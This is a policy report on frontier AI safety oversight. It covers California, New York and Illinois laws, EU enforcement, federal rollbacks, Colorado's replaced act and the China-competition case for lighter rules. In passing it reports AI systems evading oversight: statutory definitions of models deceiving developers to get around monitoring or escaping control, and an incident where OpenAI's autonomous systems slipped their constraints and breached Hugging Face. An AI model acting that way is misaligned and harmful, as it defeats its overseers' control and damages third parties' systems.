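# Political pressure, deregulation and the safety oversight of frontier AI

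## Who oversees frontier AI, and how

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A handful of companies build these models and do most of the safety checks themselves. Outside evaluators, three American states and the European Commission do some of the rest. The US federal government has a small office that tests models by agreement with their developers.

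"Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so legislators use computing power as a stand-in. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train, including any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large" frontier developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use nearly the same words.

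These thresholds leave gaps. A start-up that spends billions of its investors' money on a training run before it has sold much is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety plan, and it faces no civil fines under SB 53 because those apply only to large developers. The law doesn't cover a model that reaches the same abilities using less computing power than the threshold. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year.

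The laws also cover a narrow range of harms, leaving problems such as biased hiring software to other laws. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

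### Five jobs, seven kinds of overseer

Overseeing a dangerous product involves five jobs: setting requirements, obtaining information, testing the maker's claims, stopping an unsafe release and penalising breaches. In the US, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does much of all five for cars. It crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards, as the Associated Press noted in a report that La Nación published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It can also order recalls and seek fines.

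Frontier AI has no equivalent. The table describes its oversight as of December 2026. The state entries are based on SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The European entry is based on the European Commission's account of its own powers. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing office.

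| Body | Set requirements | Obtain information | Test claims | Stop a release | Penalise breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Writes its own safety framework | Holds nearly all of it | Runs its own tests | Yes, by its own choice | Internal discipline only |
| Outside evaluators | No | What the developer shares | Yes, with public access or access the developer grants | No | No |
| CAISI | Voluntary standards only | By agreement | By agreement, before release | No | No |
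| California, SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | Large developers must publish and follow a framework | Incident reports within 15 days; regular summaries of risk from internal use | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same duty; a state office can add rules | Incident reports within 72 hours; regular summaries; ownership statement | No | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each repeat |
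| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Same duty, from 1 January 2028 | As in New York, plus audit reports from 2028 | Yearly audit by a third party the developer hires, from 1 January 2028 | No | As in New York |
| European Commission (since 2 August 2026) | Enforces duties to assess and reduce systemic risks | Can demand it | Can demand access to the model | Can request restriction, withdrawal or recall | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

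In the United States, only the developer can stop a release on safety grounds. New York and Illinois will require registration, but not a safety licence. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, but not whether the model is safe, and neither statute has a provision for refusing a model on safety grounds. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for a company with revenue above $500 million.

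Outside evaluators have a different weakness: they depend on the companies they examine. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when developers pay them. Some evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering access to models, pay that varies with the result, and recusal. None of the three state laws requires developers to accept those conditions, though Illinois sets similar terms for its auditors.

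### The three state laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December but objected that its obligations were too broad and not specific enough, and she had already agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, bringing the act into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two states now require almost identical frameworks and transparency reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical, but California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each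 safety topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

The states differ more in who can tighten the rules later. New York's act sets up a developer-funded office inside the Department of Financial Services, and that office can write regulations and consider new reporting requirements. California's and Illinois's statutes grant no such general power, so tougher requirements there would mostly need a new law.

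Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first compulsory outside audits, which California and New York do not require, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The auditor reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether it has substantially complied with the statute. This is narrower than assessing whether the model is safe, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass.

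All three laws also share a gap in incident reporting. The theft of a frontier model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it work, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A state could therefore receive no official report of a theft that let a hostile group run the model without any safeguards, at least until somebody used it to do harm. The same injury condition applies to loss of control. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke that behaviour and involves "materially increased catastrophic risk".

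### What a safety framework contains

The central document in all of this is the safety framework, a developer's published plan for finding and limiting the severe risks of its models. Companies were writing these before any law required them to. SB 53 lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must now cover. The main ones are:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the company tests for them
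- the safeguards that follow when a model reaches a threshold
- how the company reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- the use of third parties to check the results
- security for unreleased model weights
- the response to serious incidents
- risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The remaining topics are outside standards, internal governance and how the company updates the document.

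OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as updated in April 2025, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" threshold could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI commits to having safeguards during its development as well. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decisions.

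The company picks the thresholds, runs the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. California added a fine for breaking the company's own rules, so the state's Attorney General can now sue over what was only a promise on a website. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because breaches of precise rules are easier to prove. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

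The case for this approach is that publication helps people other than the Attorney General. Outsiders can compare what a company publishes with what it does. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about compliance and protects safety staff who report dangers or violations to the authorities. These measures help mostly when someone inside the company notices a problem and is willing to report it.

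### The European Commission

European law goes further. Since 2 August 2025, it has required providers of the most advanced models in the EU to notify the Commission of those models and to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks from them. Most of the relevant companies signed a code of practice for meeting these requirements. The Commission gained the power to enforce the law's requirements a year later, and that power covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, as The Next Web reported. The EU also postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems that summer, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes, but those rules are a different part of the law.

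The maximum EU fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). For a company with €10 billion in turnover, that is €300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

The Commission can ask a provider to take a model off the market, and can fine a provider that ignores the request. It is unclear whether the Commission would use this power against a popular American product. Its AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" with the companies as its first tool of choice, and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't sufficient.

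### What Washington can do without permission

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can enforce very little, at least on safety requirements specific to frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department. In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no new legal powers have been reported. Its access to developers began with voluntary agreements under President Biden. If a company declines to hand over an unreleased model or its internal test results, the center has no known power to compel it, delay the launch or impose a fine.

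Some testing needs no special permission, because anyone with an account can test a model once it is public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the centre. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on them and found that models often answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. That finding is useful, but testing released models can't prevent their release. General law also applies to AI developers. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from a developer it suspects of deceiving customers, but it has no frontier safety standard to enforce.

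Apparently nothing in 2026 changed this. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft that would create binding federal duties for large frontier developers, but it has not become law. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) says the draft would create the first comprehensive federal AI regime.

Oversight by the executive branch is harder to assess. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration had still not published it by September. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes ways to strengthen Executive Order 14409 and argues against accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith rather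 than verifiable evidence".

An executive order can bind companies if it rests on a statute that already gives the president the power. A 2023 order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on their most powerful models, and US policy required such reporting until 2025, as Dave and colleagues note. A president could probably try the same again without waiting for Congress. But in November 2026 the AP still described the industry as largely trusted to police itself, which suggests that compulsory federal testing had not begun.

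### Three kinds of pressure

Three pressures bear on this system, and it helps to keep them apart because they act on different people.

Rolling back rules changes what the law requires. When the federal reporting requirement ended in 2025, for example, the government lost a way of obtaining information, regardless of what the companies then chose to share.

Commercial incentives have more influence on a developer's safety decisions when the law requires little. In the United States, the people who decide whether to delay a launch work for the company that loses money from the delay, so their decisions can get worse without any change in the law. Commercial incentives can also favor safety if customers or insurers penalize unsafe products.

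Political influence, which includes industry money, lobbying and pressure from the government itself, acts on officials and sometimes through them on companies. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Companies don't always push for less oversight. OpenAI, for example, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more funding.

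Rollback, the result of lobbying and the repair of a vague bill are hard to tell apart in practice. New York, for example, amended the RAISE Act before any company had to comply with it. The governor said the changes were needed because the bill was vague, but it isn't possible to tell from the text of the amendments which of the three explanations is right.

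## What counts as deregulation

Whether New York's changes to the RAISE Act were deregulation depends on what they are compared with. From January 2027, frontier developers in New York will have more duties than they had in 2024 but fewer than the legislature first voted for.

Deregulation means removing, weakening, postponing or no longer enforcing rules. The best-known examples involve economic regulation, which covers prices, entry and services in a market. When Congress deregulated American airlines in 1978, it phased out federal control of fares and routes, but the Federal Aviation Administration continued to certify aircraft and pilots. Certification is safety regulation, which exists to prevent harm.

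No American agency sets the price of ChatGPT or decides how many companies may sell chatbots, so frontier AI has very little economic regulation to remove. Deregulating it mostly means removing safety rules. This matters because competition can partly replace price rules, since a customer who pays too much can switch to another seller, but it does much less to protect the victim of a cyberattack carried out with a model the victim never used.

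Some safety rules also limit who can enter the market. A licensing requirement for frontier models would do this, and an established company might support it for that reason.

### Five forms

Governments can deregulate in at least five ways:

- Repeal ends a rule outright.
- Dilution keeps a rule but requires less, for example by replacing a duty to prevent harm with a duty to disclose it.
- Postponement moves the date on which a rule starts to apply.
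- Non-enforcement leaves the text alone while the authorities ignore breaches.
- Displacement happens when a higher law overrides a lower one and puts nothing in its place.

Non-enforcement is the hardest form of deregulation to detect. The European Commission's AI Office prefers dialogue to formal action, so a year without fines could mean that companies are complying or that the office is ignoring breaches. Showing non-enforcement would require evidence of breaches that the office knew about and did nothing about.

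Whether displacement counts as deregulation depends on what replaces the old rule. In July 2026, an EU regulation exempted most AI-enabled machinery from the main requirements of the AI Act. The same regulation requires the Commission to add corresponding safety requirements to machinery law by August 2028. If the Commission does so, the change will be a transfer between laws.

### Three baselines

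Whether a field with few rules can be deregulated depends on the baseline. Congress has never passed a frontier safety statute, so one could argue that there is nothing to remove.

The strictest baseline for measuring deregulation is the rules in force. It is also the easiest to check, because it only requires establishing whether a duty applied on a given date. But a legislature could pass a law, delay it for two years and repeal it the day before it took effect, and none of this would count as deregulation.

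Counting enacted rules that haven't yet taken effect solves that problem. Before a rule takes effect, companies hire staff and prepare for it, and the public has a promise of protection. But legislators sometimes pass a broad law intending to fix it before it takes effect, as New York did, and this baseline makes every such fix look like a rollback.

The loosest baseline compares current rules with those that would probably have passed. This requires a forecast, and people who dislike a decision against a rule will tend to overestimate its chance of passing. If every failed bill counted as deregulation, nearly every legislature would be deregulating. The baseline is useful for estimating what protection the public missed, but "regulation forgone" is a better name for that gap than "deregulation".

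### Executive Order 14110 and its reporting duties

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Its section 4.2, in the text issued by the White House, directed the Commerce Secretary to require continuing reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model", meaning a powerful general model with dangerous as well as ordinary uses. The reports had to cover:

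- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour, on subjects such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

Until the department set its own thresholds, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure California later used. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

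The order also covered hardware. Anyone who acquired or held a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and total computing power. At that rate, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. The government could therefore learn about machines capable of a frontier training run, as well as the runs that companies declared.

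These were all duties to inform. A company could report alarming test results and still release the model, because section 4.2 set no minimum level of safety.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) listed it among 78 revoked orders and memoranda, and directed officials to review what agencies had done under them and to rescind, replace or amend those actions as appropriate. Measured against the rules in force, this was a repeal of the duty to keep the federal government informed.

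The revocation probably ended a plan for quarterly reporting rather than an established routine. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) was still only a proposed rule. It would have required quarterly reports, according to the law firm Steptoe.

Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, brought back some of this on a voluntary basis. It asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This goes further than Biden's reporting duty in one respect, because officials can examine the model itself and not only the company's results. But developers can decline, and the order selects models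 by their cyber capabilities, so it might not cover a model that was unusually good at biology but ordinary at hacking.

The federal government still intervened after the revocation. The Congressional Research Service also cites the administration's decision to require Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. That decision applied to one company and did not impose a standing duty on all companies.

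### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's AI Act in May 2024. The Act covered "high-risk" systems that help decide things like who gets a job or a mortgage, and had little to do with catastrophic risk. The law firm Proskauer (2026) called it the most comprehensive AI law in the country. Its requirements for employers included risk management programmes, impact assessments, annual reviews and disclosures about algorithmic discrimination.

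Colorado first moved the start date of its AI law from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to challenge the law on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later. This was the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

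The department argued that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. A ruling on those grounds would have looked like displacement, since the Constitution would have overridden the act without replacing it. Still, "deregulation" is an odd word for striking down a law that the state was never entitled to pass.

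A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's AI act on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May, 47 days before the act was due to take effect, Governor Polis signed a replacement.

Under Colorado's 2024 act, an employer that used software to screen job applicants would have had to assess the system and take steps to prevent discrimination. Under the replacement rules described in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the employer must tell applicants about the software, explain its role within 30 days to anyone it turns down, correct wrong personal data and provide meaningful human review on request. The company that made the software must document its intended uses and known limitations. Colorado therefore dropped the duty to look for discrimination in advance, and the remaining duties may do little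 for an applicant who never questions a rejection.

Until 2030, the state's attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if a fix is possible, before suing. But the new law also adds a restriction on companies by voiding contract clauses that would make somebody else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of these tools (Holland & Knight, 2026).

Colorado's 2024 act will never take effect, as Morrison Foerster (2026) note. The duties that replace it start on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay them. Colorado is therefore adding duties to the rules in force, but it postponed and then weakened the rules it enacted in 2024. The 2024 act is the better baseline here, because companies had two years' notice of specific duties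 and then didn't have to perform them.

Legislators' reasons for replacing the law are less clear. The replacement passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. Its lead Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News that the earlier law "was pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026), which suggests the replacement was meant to fix it. But he and his colleagues introduced the bill four days after the court order, with the federal government opposing the state in the case, and the votes don't show how many legislators had changed their minds and how many expected to lose in court.

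### The EU Omnibus

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly postpones duties under the AI Act, including risk management, quality management and conformity assessments. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before these duties were due to begin for many high-risk systems. For listed uses such as recruitment, they now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

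The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. This is reasonable, because a company can't easily show that it meets an unfinished standard. The regulation's claim that it doesn't reduce the level of protection is harder to accept, because the delay has a permanent effect on some products. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A recruitment program that first goes on sale in November 2027 can stay on sale, in new copies, without ever meeting the high-risk rules. Under the old timetable, the cut-off for this exemption was August 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

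The Omnibus also weakened a duty that was already in force. Since February 2025, companies that make or use AI systems had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

The regulation does not suspend or defer frontier developers' duties for general-purpose models, as Steptoe confirms, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule in August. The Commission can no longer formally approve codes of practice through an implementing act, but this is a small change because developers can still rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate.

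In some ways the AI Office is now stronger. It has exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over AI products that a company builds on a general-purpose model from its own corporate group. It can inspect the company's premises in the EU, order access to the product and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

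### The veto of SB 1047

California's 2024 bill fits none of the five forms, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it before it became a rule. The veto counts as deregulation only if the baseline is the rules that would probably have passed. Under that baseline it is about as strong a case as possible, since both houses had approved the bill and it needed only Newsom's signature.

According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to write safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down, and assess its risks before release. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models. The bill would have required yearly outside audits from January 2026, two years before Illinois's audits begin. Its most important provision was a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, and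 none of the three state laws has an equivalent.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. The first objection has some merit, but it supports covering more models as much as it supports a veto, and the law he signed a year later also relies on a computing threshold.

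Newsom also cited federal work as a better-grounded approach, including guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Less than four months later, Trump revoked the order behind much of that work.

If the governor had signed SB 1047, California might still have rewritten it later, as Colorado and New York did with their laws, or it might have ended up in court. The veto therefore didn't necessarily deprive California of everything in the bill.

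### When a company weakens its own policy

A company that loosens its own safety policy, perhaps because a rival is about to release a better model, is not deregulating, even if the change makes the public less safe. No government has removed a rule, and the company was always free to make the change. Legislators can undo deregulation by restoring the old rule, but they must write a new rule to hold a company to a voluntary promise.

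SB 53 complicates this, because a company that rewrites its framework also changes what California can enforce against it. But the legal duty to publish a framework and follow it has not changed.

### Movement in both directions

Other rules expanded over the same two years. The table lists the changes in chronological order, and its last column separates rules about frontier models from rules about particular uses of AI.

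| Date | Change | Effect on duties | Mainly about frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Federal reporting duty ends | Yes |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 begins | Published frameworks and incident reports | Yes |
| 14 May 2026 | Colorado replaces its 2024 act | Prevention duties go before they start; notice duties follow in 2027 | No |
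| 27 July 2026 | EU Omnibus takes effect | High-risk duties move to 2027 and 2028 | No |
| 2 August 2026 | European Commission gains enforcement powers | Existing duties for general-purpose models become enforceable | Yes |
| 1 January 2027 | New York and Illinois acts begin | Incident reports and registration; Illinois audits from 2028 | Yes |

Most of the rules that were postponed or weakened cover uses of AI such as hiring and lending. The one clear repeal of rules for frontier models was federal, in January 2025. Since then, states have added duties for these models, and duties in Europe have become enforceable. The term "AI deregulation" therefore describes the federal repeal fairly, but it is a poor description of the whole period.

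The state laws don't replace everything the federal government lost. SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework, which Biden's order never did, but it doesn't require them to report planned training runs or the location of computing clusters, as the order did. Executive Order 14365 already challenges state AI laws, and Congress could override them. If Congress did so without creating federal duties, frontier developers in the United States would have fewer safety obligations than they had before Trump revoked Biden's order.

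## The case for lighter rules

In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House wrote that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". People who favor lighter rules usually give one or more of four reasons: China would otherwise overtake the US, legislators would pick the wrong rules, people would die because of delays, or compliance costs would protect the biggest companies from competition.

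### Competition with China

The argument about China has three premises:

- Safety rules slow American developers by an amount that matters.
- Chinese developers don't slow down as well.
- The world is safer if an American developer reaches each new capability first.

If all three are true, a rule could work as intended on American companies and still leave everyone worse off. Even people who think AI is dangerous can accept this argument. Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief who now also leads a White House AI task force, talks about the dangers, but he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). He added that being first would put the US in a better position to deal with the risks. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has put the American lead at six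 to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

Most estimates of the lead are close to Sacks's. From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to the research group Epoch AI. CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months after testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. But Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March.

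The choice of tests probably explains much of this disagreement. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its own tests in advance and included some that weren't public, which are harder to train for. On CAISI's tests, the model performed like one released eight months earlier. CAISI belongs to the US government, so it isn't neutral, but its method is more convincing than a developer's own choice of benchmarks. The gap may also be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that in late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on one widely used index and the best public American model scored 65. It put the possible lag at up to nine months.

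The Action Plan doesn't estimate how much time safety rules would take out of a lead of seven or eight months. The state laws mostly require documents and incident reports, which staff can prepare while training continues. If Congress went further and turned the voluntary 30-day review in Executive Order 14409 into a compulsory wait before release, each American model would come out a month later. The lead in public releases would shrink by one month in total, not by another month with each new model, and developers could keep working during the wait. A cap on the computing power used for training would be more serious, because it would slow progress itself and the loss would grow for as long as the cap lasted.

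Supporters of lighter rules can reply that small burdens add up. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* reports that Sacks complained of "a growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes". The possibility that burdens add up is a reason to track the total delay, but a weak reason to oppose rules that cause almost no delay.

Rules that slow American companies might also slow Chinese developers, who learn a lot from American models. One way they do this is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges that targeted software engineering and long tasks. It also cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs,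 which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half. If American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer to learn from them, and the gap might barely change.

The evidence behind that estimate is thin, and the result depends on the policy. ChinaTalk concludes that release delays would probably preserve the true gap, while limits on computing power or research methods would shrink the US lead, though probably not eliminate it. American companies are also trying to stop distillation, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If this lasts, the American lead should grow, but China's remaining progress would be its own and wouldn't slow down when American progress did. This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer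 (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what the gap would be if the US slowed down, rather than how big it is today.

Chinese developers also face rules. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. The US has no equivalent requirement. But the measures largely concern content, including political content, and they exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public, so they can delay a launch in China but do little to slow training.

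Clayton is probably right that being first has some value. 80,000 Hours expects China to match Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that raised national security concerns earlier in 2026, within months. Until then, American defenders can use the stronger model to find and fix flaws in their software. But this only works if the developer keeps the model under control and away from attackers, which safety rules are meant to ensure. In July, the danger came from the country in the lead, when OpenAI's autonomous systems slipped their constraints and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

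A lead also improves safety only if the leader eventually uses it to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a specific target, "get ahead first" is a reason to put off safety rules indefinitely.

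### What the chip sales show

If every month counts, the US shouldn't be selling China the hardware it needs to catch up. The White House's own Action Plan described denying adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of national security. But in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, an older but still powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese buyers. A Commerce Department rule the following month allowed case-by-case approvals, with the US taking 25 percent of the revenue.

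On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the normally confidential licensing records. Nvidia and its rival AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the department had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The table shows the four best-known buyers, with figures from Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* and The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

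| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of request | On the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | All | Since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | About 8% | Since June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | All | Since June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | All | Since June 2026 |

The committee criticised approvals for listed military companies "like Alibaba and Tencent". This is fair for Tencent, but the Pentagon had listed Alibaba only briefly in February before withdrawing the list, and didn't list the company again until after the approvals.

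Approval also did not guarantee delivery. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) point out in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. Some clearly shipped later, because Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October. It has since stopped all H200 shipments there, including those the government had approved. The records are therefore better evidence of what the administration was willing to allow than of how much computing power China gained.

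There is a serious case for the sales. Officials seem to have concluded that selling China an older chip while holding back newer ones could slow its efforts to make its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. If they were right, the sales might protect the American lead in the long run, but that benefit is uncertain, and Chinese developers get more computing power now. A government willing to make that trade can't also claim that a month of safety testing would set the US back too far.

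Policy has since become stricter. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, recently cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Controls like these can protect the American lead while leaving all safety rules in place.

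### Rules that come too early

Another argument for lighter rules, which doesn't depend on competition with China, is that legislators can't predict how a new technology will develop, and a bad prediction is hard to remove once it is in a statute. The general law on fraud, negligence and crime already covers much of the harm, so waiting would do little damage compared with what acting early could do. Dickinson (2026) warns in *Law Proofing the Future* that premature regulation "may lock in early designs, stifle experimentation, and entrench incumbents".

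*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives an example of how technical definitions can become outdated. Many proposals identify frontier models by a technical threshold, such as computing power. Developers then found that they could make an existing model much better at reasoning by adding another stage of training. Many of the thresholds would have missed the resulting models, although these were plainly at the frontier.

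Epoch AI's data suggest that California's threshold of 10^26 operations has a similar problem. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train and xAI's Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10^26, but GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's capability index and Grok 3 scored 139. If these estimates are right, the threshold covers Grok 3 but not the more capable GPT-5, although Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative.

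Dickinson's argument is weakest where it relies on general law. Courts usually award damages after the harm has happened, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. The White House's March 2026 framework for Congress would also weaken some of this protection. It would keep general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, but it proposes that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or penalise developers when somebody else uses their product unlawfully. The victim of a cyberattack might then be able to sue only an anonymous hacker.

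Ball proposes similar protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse, but only for developers that opt in to oversight by a government-authorised private body, which would check that they met a heightened standard of care. Unlike a simple ban on state penalties, this plan would give the public something in return for protecting developers.

Legislators could also deal with outdated rules by adding a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless they renew it. This would force them to reconsider a threshold like 10^26. But opponents would only need to block the renewal, which is usually easier than passing a repeal. Companies might also put off hiring safety staff for a duty that could soon disappear. It would be safer to set an expiry date only for the technical definitions and keep the underlying duty, provided the old definitions stayed in force until the legislature or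 an agency replaced them.

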